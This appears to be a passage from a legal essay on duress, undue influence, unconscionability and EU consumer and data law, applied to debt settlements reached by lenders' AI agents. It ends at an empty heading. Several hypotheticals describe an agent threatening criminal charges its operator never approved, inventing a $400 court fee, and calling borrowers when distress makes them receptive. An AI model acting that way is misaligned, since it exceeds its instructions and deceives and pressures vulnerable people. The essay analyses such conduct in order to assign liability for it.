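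Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. He would treat a demand to give up a claim as unjustified if the party making the demand had deliberately created or increased the other side's vulnerability, had no defence to the claim, and did not genuinely believe it had one. The airline had increased the agency's vulnerability by cutting the agency's supply of tickets. In his view, the agency lost only because it had not proved that the airline's belief in its defence was insincere.

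Lord Hodge objected that a company may lawfully demand a large payment before it agrees to a new contract, and he saw no difference in principle between that and demanding that the other side give up a claim. Lord Burrows replied that demanding the other side give up a claim is dishonest when the company knows it has no defence to it. He also thought that businesses would find it harder to apply a test of whether conduct was "reprehensible" than a test of what someone believed.

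Lord Burrows has the stronger argument, at least for settlements. Someone who demands a high price for a new contract is bargaining over rights that neither side has yet, whereas a company that uses pressure to avoid paying money it knows it owes is taking away a right the other side already has. His test is hard to satisfy because the victim must prove what the company believed, but he pointed out that the less reasonable a belief is, the more evidence a court will want that it was sincere. The majority's narrower view is nonetheless the law in England, so it applies to settlements there.

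### Why unequal power is not enough

The result follows partly from a long-standing rule that English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power. Lord Hodge defended the rule by pointing out that commercial parties negotiate to get rights they do not already have, and the stronger party can often insist on terms that an equal would refuse. A monopoly supplier may usually refuse to deal, so it may also demand a harsh price. If judges could undo such bargains because they disapproved of them, companies would not know which contracts they could rely on. Judges have therefore left the regulation of monopolies and unequal power to Parliament, except where specific doctrines apply, such as those on abuse of trust and exploitation of weakness.

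The rule also helps poorer borrowers, since few lenders would accept promises that inequality alone could void. But it leaves some plainly objectionable conduct without a remedy. In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*, a cigarette distributor demanded £17,000 from a customer for a stolen consignment, genuinely but mistakenly believing that the customer was liable. The distributor threatened to withdraw the customer's credit, and the customer paid. The Court of Appeal found no duress because the distributor had acted in good faith. Yet by the time of the appeal, the distributor knew it had no right to the money and still refused to return it. One of the judges said he was concerned about the outcome.

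Leaving the matter to Parliament also assumes that Parliament has dealt with it. Times Travel argued that the waiver broke the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, lost on that point at trial and did not appeal it. Canadian courts may be more willing to intervene. A Canadian textbook that Lord Hodge cites describes the test for duress there as whether one party took unfair advantage of unequal bargaining power. That test seems right to require unfair advantage as well as inequality. The weak point of the English position is that it tolerates demands the stronger party knows to be unfounded.

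This reasoning concerned dealings between businesses. In the cigarette case, the court noted that the parties were not a supplier and a consumer. Lord Hodge thought there might be more room for the doctrine where threats were not commercial, because it would be less likely to interfere with legislation. If a lender's AI agent calls a person at home, she therefore has a somewhat better chance than the travel agency had, but the case does not guarantee that she would win.

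### What the AI agent said, and who answers for it

Suppose a lender has approved a statement that it will report a borrower's missed payments unless she agrees to a plan by Friday. The statement is the lender's own because the lender chose the words. If the lender may lawfully report the missed payments, the main question is whether threatening to do so is still improper.

The legal scholar Elhauge distinguishes a warning, where the threatened action would have happened even if nobody could have made a threat, from a contrived threat, where it would not have. He considers only the contrived threat coercive. To tell which one a lender made, an assessor could look at borrowers who were equally far behind but never answered the telephone. The lender could not have used the agent to threaten them, so how often it reported them gives some indication of what it would have done without a threat.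 The comparison is imperfect because a lender may think that people who don't answer are less likely to repay, and report them sooner.

Suppose the agent tells a borrower that she will face criminal charges if she refuses, although the lender never approved this and had told the agent to discuss only repayment. A threat of prosecution is improper under section 176. The lender will probably argue that the threat was the agent's, but courts have so far given such arguments little support.

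*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

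On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held that a chatbot's false answers were the commercial conduct of the company using it. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it, and that its source material was accurate. The court reasoned that Aesthetify had put the chatbot into use and had enough control over it, as shown when the company easily stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court left open whether leading questions from a user would change the result. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026,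 with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Another German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the information for themselves, according to Schneier and Sanders's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). Google told Tech Newsday that this ruling was not final either (*German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision, but it notes that a California law of 2025 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

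These cases all concern false information, not threats. Applying them to threats is an inference, but a strong one, because an institution that uses an agent to get agreements controls the agent's threats as much as its other statements. Even if a court treated the agent as an outsider, section 175 of the Restatement would let the borrower undo the contract unless the lender, in good faith and without reason to know of the duress, had given something of value or materially relied on the agreement. A lender that records every call will find it hard to show that it had no reason to know of the duress.

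A lender's AI agent may invent a consequence, such as a $400 court fee that falls due at midnight. This can be a threat if the lender appears able to impose the fee, but misrepresentation is often the easier claim. Deceit generally requires proof that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, which is hard to prove if no employee knew the agent would make it. Negligent misrepresentation depends instead on whether the company took reasonable care. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a customer C$650.88 in damages on this ground, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and he had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Damages do not cancel a settlement, so a borrower who wants to cancel one would also have to ask the court to undo the agreement.

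### Losing the remedy, and proving the threat

A person who agrees under duress can lose the right to cancel by waiting too long or by behaving as though she accepts the contract. Under the Restatement, as quoted by the Connecticut Supreme Court (1994), she loses it if, after the pressure has ended, she treats what she received in a way inconsistent with cancelling. New York courts look for both a significant delay and acceptance of a benefit, which can include the other side's forbearance. In *Feyh v. Brandtjen Kluge Inc*, a New York case, a man lost his claim of duress because he waited a long time to raise it and paid the notes that the disputed agreement required.

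This rule is especially dangerous for someone on a repayment plan, because the extra time to pay is a forbearance and each monthly payment looks like acceptance. If the borrower in the invented case waits four months, she will have paid $400, including $100 towards the fees she disputes, and the lender will say she has confirmed the settlement.

Her best answer is that the pressure has not ended. In *John Burd v. Antilles Yachting Services, Inc* (Swan, 2012), the Virgin Islands Supreme Court overturned a ruling that a debtor had ratified his agreements, because the evidence did not show that he had done so after the duress stopped. If the lender can still report the borrower as soon as she misses a payment, she can argue that she keeps paying for the same reason she agreed. She would be unwise to rely on this argument for long. A written objection soon after the call would make it much harder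 for the lender to treat her payments as acceptance. In the 2012 shipping case, the customers accepted the owners' terms under protest and explained why they had no time to do otherwise.

An Ontario court held an employee to an agreement even though it thought he had signed under economic duress, because he later behaved as though he accepted it. His manager had confronted him without notice and had him sign a promise to pay a client's debt. He had no chance to consult a lawyer and had good reason to fear for his job.

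The person who claims duress normally has to prove it. The best evidence is the recording or full transcript of the call, because an AI agent can word things differently each time and the lender's approved script doesn't prove what this borrower heard. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline admitted that the words were misleading. A borrower who agreed by phone may have only her memory and perhaps a note of the time, while the lender has the recording or transcript.

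A court can respond to that imbalance by drawing an inference against the party that fails to produce evidence. When Air Canada produced no evidence about the price of the bereavement fare, the tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. A lender that deletes its recordings after a borrower complains should expect a similar inference. The borrower should also ask for the agent's instructions on the date of the call, later changes to them, and the lender's records of how it handled her dispute. These may show whether anyone examined the fees before the agent asked her to give up her objection. If nobody did, the lender will struggle to show that it genuinely believed it had a defence.

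Time to think matters as well. In another Ontario case, a consultant had been able to take a draft agreement away and get legal advice, and the court counted this against his claim of duress. The recording of the borrower's call would show whether the agent offered to send her the terms and ring back, or pressed her to answer before she hung up.

### Applying the test to the borrower

The agent told the borrower that the lender would report her debt unless she accepted the plan and dropped her $300 dispute. This has the form of a threat, and the lender is responsible for it because it gave the agent those terms. She may have had no reasonable alternative if she was about to apply for a flat. But the warning may not have been a significant cause of her agreement if she would have dropped the dispute for the plan alone.

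Her difficulty is showing that the threat was improper. If the lender was entitled to report her missed payments and honestly believed that the fees were valid, an English court would probably find no duress. The lender would resemble the cigarette distributor, which used lawful pressure to collect money it thought it was owed, although she has a little more room to argue because she is a consumer. An American court following the Restatement would also ask whether the threat breached the lender's duty of good faith under the loan contract, and whether the settlement's terms were unfair. On the facts so far, she has shown neither, so the settlement would probably survive this test in both countries.

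The added fact most likely to change the result is a term in the loan contract that bars the lender from reporting a debt while it is in dispute. The agent would then have threatened a breach of contract, so the borrower would no longer need to rely on the rare cases in which a lawful threat counts as duress. She would still have to prove that the threat caused her to agree and that she had no reasonable alternative.

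If the report was lawful, she would need evidence of how she came to be in arrears. Suppose the agent had told her on an earlier call that she could hold back her payments while the lender reviewed the fees, and the lender then used the missed payments to make her drop the dispute. That is close to what the shipowners did, and even the majority in *Times Travel* might call it illegitimate. Evidence that the lender knew the fees were wrong would help her under Lord Burrows's test if the lender had also deliberately made her more vulnerable, but that knowledge alone would probably not be enough for the majority.

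If she won, cancelling the settlement would revive her dispute, but it would normally also end the twelve-month plan, and the lender could again demand the arrears at once. A borrower who needs the plan more than the $300 may therefore be better off not pursuing a duress claim, even a good one.

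## Testing for undue influence and unconscionability

Someone who cannot prove an improper threat may still get out of an agreement by proving undue influence, which concerns abused trust or dominance, or unconscionability, which concerns unfair bargaining and unfair terms. Either could apply even if an AI agent stays polite for the whole call.

### Actual and presumed undue influence

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts. Lord Nicholls explained that judges look at how someone came to agree and undo the transaction if the other side used unacceptable means.

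Overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, is actual undue influence and now largely overlaps with duress. But a person can take unfair advantage of influence he already has, without threatening or even urging anyone. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge their future property for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure but inferred it because the children were still under their father's control and knew nothing of business, and because the father never came to court to explain himself.

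To establish presumed undue influence, the person who wants to undo the transaction must normally show that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Otherwise, a parent might have to justify every birthday present from a child. If she shows both, the judge will infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. The worse the deal is for her, the more convincing the explanation must be.

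In a few relationships, a claimant does not have to prove that she trusted the other party. Judges presume that parents have influence over their children, guardians over their wards, trustees over beneficiaries, solicitors over clients and doctors over patients, and they hear no evidence to the contrary. The presumption does not cover husbands and wives, because spouses often give each other large benefits out of affection. It does not cover a bank's customer either. She would have to prove that she placed enough trust in the bank, and Lord Nicholls thought this would happen only exceptionally.

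### Whether relying on a chatbot counts

Suppose an assistant in a lender's app has spent a year telling a borrower which bills to pay first and moving money between her accounts. It then recommends that she accept the lender's offer to settle a dispute, and she accepts without reading the terms.

The borrower has a good argument that the presumption of undue influence applies. Lord Nicholls said the amount of trust matters, not the type of relationship, and he cited older cases about people whose duty was to advise someone or manage her property. The assistant did both. He also said influence can work without overt persuasion, which fits a borrower who has got used to following the assistant's suggestions. Since the lender runs the assistant, the lender would have used her trust for its own benefit.

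The lender could answer that the customer knew the app was the lender's, and that she trusted it to do sums, as she would a calculator, but never trusted the lender to put her interests first. The lender could add that if regular use of an app were enough to show that kind of trust, banks would have to justify in court almost anything they sold through their own assistants.

That last worry seems exaggerated, because an ordinary savings account does not call for an explanation. The distinction between trusting the software and trusting the lender is more serious, but it is hard to maintain if the lender advertised the assistant as a guide to managing money. Records showing that she nearly always followed its advice would help her prove reliance. *Etridge* was about spouses and banks, so applying it to a chatbot is an inference, but its test seems broad enough to cover an assistant that has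 acted as a long-term adviser.

A debt-collection agent calling for the first time is a much weaker case. A borrower who disputes the lender's fees has shown that she does not trust the lender to look after her. She might still rely on Lord Nicholls's remark that the doctrine also covers exploiting a vulnerable person, but she would need evidence of particular vulnerability, such as an illness the agent knew about.

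### Unfair process and unfair terms

Unconscionability does not depend on trust. *Upgrading Unconscionability* (Boliek, 2022) traces it to a 1686 English case in which Lord Jeffreys condemned a loan at 250 per cent interest to a man in desperate circumstances. Judges were reluctant to undo a bargain only because the price was bad. In the early nineteenth century, US Chief Justice Marshall held that an excessive price counted towards unconscionability but was not enough alone.

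Two American texts now state the rule. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, applies when a judge finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable when it was made. The judge may refuse to enforce the contract, enforce the rest without the clause, or limit the clause to avoid an unconscionable result. The parties may first present evidence about the contract's commercial setting, purpose and effect. Section 208 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives judges the same choices for contracts in general, so it is more relevant to a debt settlement. Neither section defines "unconscionable".

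Courts have filled the gap with a two-part test. Procedural unconscionability concerns the bargaining, for example whether one side hid a term or left the other no real choice. Substantive unconscionability concerns the terms themselves. Most American courts require some of each, but some weigh them on a sliding scale. The California Supreme Court explained the scale in *Armendariz* (2000), a case about employees who had to arbitrate their claims. The more oppressive the terms are, the less evidence of unfair bargaining a court needs, and vice versa.

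The scale makes sense because people with real choices seldom accept terrible terms, so such terms are some evidence that the bargaining was unfair. But if a judge relies on this too heavily, a harsh clause would prove both unfair terms and unfair bargaining, and the test would in effect have only one part.

### Furniture on credit in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the best-known American case, *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, in 1965. Williams had bought household goods from the company in instalments since 1957. Its printed contracts treated each purchase as a lease until she had paid in full. An obscure clause spread every payment across all her unpaid purchases, so she owned none of them outright until she had paid off the whole account.

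By April 1962 she had reduced her balance to $164. She then bought a stereo for $514.95. If the company divided her next $100 in proportion to what she owed, about $24 would go towards the older goods and $76 towards the stereo, and she would still owe something on every item. She soon defaulted, and the company tried to take back everything it had sold her since December 1957. By then she had paid about $1,400 on purchases of $1,800. The company knew that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month, because the back of the stereo contract listed this income and the name of her social worker.

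A lower court condemned the company's conduct but thought it had no power to help her. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It described unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. Grossly unequal bargaining power can remove meaningful choice, as can fine print that a person has no reasonable chance of understanding. Someone who signs without reading ordinarily takes the risk of a bad bargain, but the court thought it unlikely that a person with little bargaining power had consented to every term of a commercially unreasonable contract when she hardly knew what the terms were. Because the trial court had made no findings on unconscionability, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without striking down the clause itself.

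### A $14,500 fee to complain about Uber

Canada's leading case concerned David Heller, who delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. He had to click "I agree" twice on a standard contract of about 14 pages before he could begin work. One clause sent all disputes to mediation and then arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. Starting that process cost about US$14,500, before any travel or legal costs, and the contract did not mention the fee. Heller earned C$400 to C$600 a week, or at most C$31,200 a year before taxes and expenses. In 2017 he started a class action claiming that he was an employee, and Uber asked the court to halt the lawsuit in favour of arbitration.

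In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Uber's arbitration clause was unconscionable. They required unequal bargaining power, meaning that one party could not adequately protect its interests when making the contract, and a resulting "improvident" bargain, which unduly helps the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker.

The majority described two common forms of inequality. In the first, someone needs an agreement so badly that she would accept almost any terms, like a ship's captain who needs rescuing. Nearly any deal improves her position, so the judge asks whether the stronger party gained too much, perhaps by charging far more than the market price. In the second, only one side understands what the terms mean, so the judge asks whether they defeat what the other side could reasonably have expected. Heller's case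 was of the second kind. Even if he had read every page, he would have had no reason to suspect that a reference to arbitration rules concealed a fee close to his annual income.

The majority did not treat a standard form contract alone as proof of inequality. Such contracts are often useful, and a good explanation can make up for terms that are hard to understand. But a standard form can deprive people of remedies they reasonably expected, as Uber's did.

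### How much inequality should count

Uber had argued for a stricter test, used by some Canadian appeal courts, that required a grossly unfair transaction, no independent advice, an overwhelming imbalance of power, and a stronger party that knowingly took advantage. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected it, partly because accidental exploitation harms the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation does. This matters for AI agents because a lender's employees may not know that its agent is talking to someone desperate. Under *Heller*, the borrower does not have to prove that anyone knew.

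English judges have been much more cautious. In 1974 Lord Denning suggested that duress, undue influence and several other defences all rested on inequality of bargaining power. According to Barnhizer's *Inequality of Bargaining Power* (2005), English courts soon rejected the idea as unworkable. *Times Travel* later confirmed that English law has no such general doctrine. Lord Denning had required very unfair terms as well as unequal bargaining power, so England seems to have rejected a doctrine much like Canada's current one. Barnhizer writes that inequality alone is not enough to undo a contract in the United States either.

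Justice Brown agreed that Uber's clause was invalid but objected to the majority's reasoning. He would have held the clause contrary to public policy because it denied Heller any way to have a dispute decided according to law. In his view, the majority's test gave judges no meaningful guidance and would make contracts less certain. Justice Côté dissented and would have sent the dispute to arbitration if Uber advanced the money to start it.

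Justice Brown has a point, since a lender cannot easily tell from the word "improvident" how much it may demand. Uber's test would have been clearer on some points, but it would also have protected a company that never knowingly exploited the people signing its contracts because it never met them. The added certainty doesn't seem to justify that protection when software conducts the negotiations.

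Barnhizer thinks courts judge power by a person's social position at one moment, when they should ask what each side could have done to improve its position before, during and after the deal. A borrower in arrears, for example, has some power because the lender wants to be paid and may prefer a repayment plan to a lawsuit. This correction is useful as long as judges remember Sommers and Bohns's finding that refusal looks much easier to people who only imagine the request.

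### The effect on prices and credit

Judge Danaher, who dissented in *Williams*, warned that refusing to enforce harsh terms could hurt the people it was meant to help. Many people on public relief need credit, and some shops will risk selling to them only at prices that give the shops some protection. He said one could only speculate about the effect on thousands of other instalment sales.

Suppose a shop sells $500 of goods on credit to each of 100 customers, and ten of them default. A clause like Walker-Thomas's lets the shop recover an extra $200 from each defaulter, or $2,000 in total. Without the clause, the shop might charge every customer $20 more to make up for that amount, or stop selling to those most likely to default.

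The customers might gladly pay the $20, however, to insure against losing a houseful of furniture, which is usually worth far more to a family than to a second-hand dealer. If customers knew about the clause and disliked it that much, a competing shop could attract them by leaving it out. The objection is therefore strongest for terms that customers notice.

Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, who led the drafting of the restatement for the American Law Institute, use the same idea in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* to explain what "imbalance" in bargaining power should mean. They argue that an imbalance arises when consumers lack information or the capacity to use it, or when businesses use tactics that defeat competition, such as making it hard to say no. In their view, a difference in size or sophistication does not necessarily create an imbalance, because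 competition may remove exploitative terms.

The restatement's test is whether a term affects the decisions of a substantial number of consumers. A gym member who accepts a high cancellation fee for a lower monthly price usually understands the trade, so competition can limit the fee. Hardly anyone chooses a gym for its arbitration clause. The drafters think most standard terms have similarly little effect on consumers' decisions, so the restatement presumes that standard terms are procedurally unconscionable. A court would still have to find the terms themselves unfair before holding them unconscionable.

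This answers part of Judge Danaher's objection. If customers never considered a term, their purchases do not show that they preferred it to a higher price. But this does not prove that credit would remain available without the term, which depends on how much the term is worth to lenders. Courts rarely have good evidence about that.

The UK Supreme Court faced a similar objection in 2025 in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, which concerned a couple who had remortgaged jointly. Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* explains that a lender must now take precautions against undue influence whenever more than a trivial part of a joint, non-commercial loan benefits only one borrower. The bank argued that this would make mortgages more expensive. According to Excello Law's *Residential Loans*, the court did not accept the argument and noted that the rule fitted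 the responsible lending that regulators already required. The court's view is a reasonable prediction rather than a measurement of what happened to mortgage prices.

The market test needs adjusting for debt settlements. A borrower who must drop a dispute to get a repayment plan knows about that term and may be thinking mainly about it. But she cannot take the debt elsewhere, so noticing the term does not help her.

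### Limits of the defence against standard terms

Unconscionability may also be the wrong argument against terms that harm many people a little. Zipursky and Takhshid discuss *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* in *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*. Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for a "free" phone and then had to pay $30.22 in tax. They sued for false advertising and fraud, and their claim became part of a proposed class action, but their contract required customers to arbitrate individually. California's highest court had held that such clauses could be unconscionable when a company was accused of cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule.

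Zipursky and Takhshid think the result was wrong but defend part of the reasoning. They argue that unconscionability traditionally requires a shocking injustice between the two parties in court, whereas California's judges were making a public-policy argument about how these clauses affect consumers generally. A year later, in a case about nursing homes, the Supreme Court left room for a genuine unconscionability defence. Zipursky and Takhshid fear that if lawyers present every complaint about standard terms as unconscionability, judges will enforce any term that does not shock them.

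Boliek is more hopeful about the doctrine. She examined 814 decisions and found a small but significant number in which courts used it to reject terms other than arbitration clauses. Courts in California and several other states had also used it against a significant number of arbitration clauses, despite the federal statute. The doctrine still works in some cases, but Zipursky and Takhshid's worry remains, because a few successful challenges do little for everyone else who accepted the same terms.

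An AI agent can make that gap very large. A judge may not be shocked that a borrower gave up a claim worth $150 on average. If the agent gets the same concession from 100,000 borrowers, the lender avoids about $15 million in expected refunds. Public policy, or action by a regulator, addresses that total better than 100,000 separate arguments about unconscionability.

### What an AI agent adds

Customers who sign a standard form can expect the same terms as everyone else, so a ruling on one contract is useful to the rest. AI agents can remove that uniformity. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) describes systems that tailor terms to each consumer's behaviour and estimated risk, and agents that can adjust an interest rate during the relationship without a human approving each change. A lender's agent could similarly offer confident borrowers a plan without conditions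 and demand a concession only from those who sounded desperate.

When a lender tailors its offers, its records of what it offered other people can also be evidence. If borrowers with similar debts and payment histories got the same plan without giving anything up, the lender seems to have obtained the concession because the borrower was desperate. Under *Heller*, that would help to show that the lender gained too much. A lender may have good reasons to treat borrowers differently, such as a higher risk of default, but it should be able to state those reasons.

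An agent may also choose when to ask. The Canadian majority accepted that a person can be at a disadvantage because of her circumstances at the time, even if she usually manages her affairs well. Suppose the lender's software learns that borrowers agree more often just after their rent payment bounces, and starts calling them then. The call records and the rule that triggered the calls would be strong evidence of unfair bargaining. If the call came then by chance, a Canadian court would still take the borrower's need into account, though an American judge might think the lender had done less wrong.

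The same technology could make the bargaining fairer. An agent can explain a clause in plain words, illustrate it with the borrower's own figures, and answer the same question repeatedly. If an agent had told Heller that starting a complaint would cost US$14,500, he could not have said that the fee was hidden, but he would still have had to accept the clause to get the work. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar point about independent advice, which can help someone understand a contract but does not make her less desperate.

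Explanations can also protect the institution more than the customer. Bar-Gill and colleagues warn that the more a business discloses, the harder it becomes to prove unfair bargaining, even if people take in little of it. An assessor should therefore check what the customer understood. Her questions and the accuracy of the agent's answers, for instance, are much better evidence of this than a recording of the agent reading out the terms.

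### Scoring the borrower's agreement

The borrower in the invented case probably has no claim for undue influence. She was disputing the lender's fees when its agent called, and nothing suggests that she trusted the lender with her affairs or that the agent dominated her.

The first part of the unconscionability test is the unfairness of the bargaining, which is moderate here. She depended on the lender for a plan and could not change its terms, but the demand to drop her dispute was not in fine print. The unfairness would be greater if the agent refused her time to think or misled her about what she was giving up.

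The terms score lower. She gives up a dispute worth $150 on average, and in return the lender waits up to a year for its money without charging interest. Her balance averages $650 over the twelve months, so at 10 per cent interest the delay costs the lender about $65. Holding back the credit report costs it little, so the lender gains about $85 on a $1,200 debt. That may be a hard bargain, but it is far less harsh than charging a delivery driver most of a year's income to make a complaint.

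Changing the facts shows how the two parts interact:

| What happened | Unfair process | Unfair terms | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent explained the terms and gave her a week to decide | Low | Low | The settlement stands |
| The agent demanded an answer at once and called the dispute "a formality" | High | Low | It probably stands, though she may have a claim for misrepresentation |
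| The agent explained the terms, but she had to give up every claim against the lender, including ones she did not yet know about | Low to moderate | High | Uncertain, with her best chance in a court that uses a sliding scale |
| The agent rushed her into giving up every claim | High | High | A court would probably refuse to enforce the waiver |

A Canadian court could reach the last two results more easily, because it would not need proof that the lender meant to exploit her. It would probably still enforce the settlement on the original facts, since the lender's gain is modest.

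If she succeeded, she could end up better off than after a successful claim of duress, which would normally cancel her repayment plan too. Under section 208, a judge may remove the unconscionable term and enforce the rest, so she might keep the plan and still pursue her dispute. The lender would object that it gave her the plan in exchange for the waiver. Justice Brown raised a similar difficulty in *Heller*, where he thought that removing part of the arbitration clause would rewrite the parties' bargain. A court can check the lender's objection against its records. If the lender routinely gives the same plan to borrowers who have no dispute to drop, it probably did not give her the plan in exchange for the waiver.

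## Applying data-protection and consumer law on unequal power

Under contract law, unequal power alone does not release anyone from an agreement, but some European statutes address it more directly. Consent under data-protection law depends on whether the person was free to refuse despite any imbalance of power, and consumer law forbids businesses from exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers. A regulator can penalise a lender under either law even if a court would enforce the borrower's settlement.

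### When consent to data use is free

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The organisation must prove that the consent was valid, whereas someone who claims duress must normally prove the threat. People can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

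Suppose a lender's AI agent offers a repayment plan only if the borrower lets the lender use two years of her bank transactions for marketing. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone judging whether her consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether the contract depends on her consenting to data use it does not need. The lender may need her recent income to set affordable payments, but it does not need her shopping history. Recital 43, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the regulation, presumes that consent obtained on such a condition is not free. It presumes the same when an organisation bundles several uses of data that people could reasonably accept or refuse separately.

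Under Recital 43, consent should also not count as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. A benefits office whose AI agent asks a claimant for access to her phone records would therefore find it hard to rely on her consent. European regulators take a similar view of employers, because employees can rarely refuse them without worrying about the consequences.

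These rules help only when an institution relies on consent. A lender that reports missed payments to a credit bureau usually relies on another ground, its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the borrower's. The borrower can object to the report, but the lender does not have to show that she agreed to it. The strict test for consent may encourage institutions to stop asking for it, although they must then justify the data use in some other way.

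### Meta and the price of refusing

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining people's Facebook accounts with data about them from other websites and apps without their consent. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, challenged the order, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that people can still give valid consent to a company that dominates its market. But it also held that dominance can create a clear imbalance and leave users unable to refuse without detriment, so it is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, which Meta must prove.

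The court added that users must be able to refuse data uses that are not necessary for the service and still use the service. The company should offer them an equivalent version without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

In November 2023, Meta began asking European users to accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web, so refusing cost about €120 a year. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national privacy regulators, concluded that large platforms offering only this choice would in most cases not obtain valid consent. It urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms, because the choice did not include an equivalent service that used less personal data. By then Meta had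 added a free option with less personalised advertising, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

"Consent or pay" therefore remains possible in the EU, but a dominant platform takes a serious legal risk if it offers users only a choice between tracking and a fee. Britain's privacy regulator also allows the model if a company can show that people choose freely, and its 2025 guidance lists the balance of power and the size of the fee among the factors to consider. In *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, asks the EU to ban such schemes, arguing that nobody should have to give up data or pay extra to avoid tracking.

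A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat a local newspaper the same as Facebook. Readers who dislike the newspaper's fee can get their news elsewhere, whereas someone whose friends and customers are all on Facebook has a much worse outside option (the best she can do without agreeing). The Court of Justice's approach takes account of that difference, but the word "appropriate" gives companies and users little idea of how much a company may charge people who refuse.

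### Pressure as an unfair commercial practice

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers dealings between businesses and consumers, whether or not they involve personal data. It forbids aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. To count as aggressive, a practice must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise make.

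The directive defines undue influence differently from English contract law. A business exerts undue influence if it exploits a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. She does not have to trust the business, so a lender can exert undue influence over a borrower who has never trusted it. Britain kept nearly the same definition after leaving the EU, and it is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

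In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered a Polish phone company that sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts. Customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if the courier warned, for example, that a delay would mean worse terms later or a penalty. The court also explained that influence can be undue without being unlawful.

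The directive's test is much more useful to a borrower than the English law of duress. In *Times Travel*, the travel agency had almost no argument for duress because the airline had the right to cut off its tickets. Under the directive, a lender that has the right to report a missed payment can still be found to have used that right to apply undue pressure.

The directive lists five factors for a court to weigh together, and a consumer does not need to show all of them. The first is the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice, so a ninth call in a week counts against a lender, as does a call late at night. The second is threatening or abusive language. The third is whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, such as a recent bereavement. The fourth is any disproportionate obstacle to using her contractual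 rights, for instance if a lender's AI agent takes payments instantly but the lender accepts complaints only by post. The fifth is whether the business threatened to do something it cannot legally do.

The factor about misfortune is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires the business to have been aware of the misfortune. Suppose the lender's software detects distress in a borrower's voice, labels the call "high receptiveness" and prompts the agent to ask again. Perhaps no employee ever sees the label. It would be odd if automation let the lender escape responsibility for information it collected and used, but the directive was not written with such systems in mind, and a lender could contest the point. The Canadian test in *Heller* avoids the problem because it does not require the stronger party to know about the weakness.

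When judging a practice's effect on the "average consumer", European courts assume that this person is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If the practice foreseeably affects a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people, the court considers an average member of that group instead. In either case, a judge has to imagine how someone else would respond to pressure, which Sommers and Bohns found that people misjudge. Data on what the lender's borrowers actually did would be a better guide.

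### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

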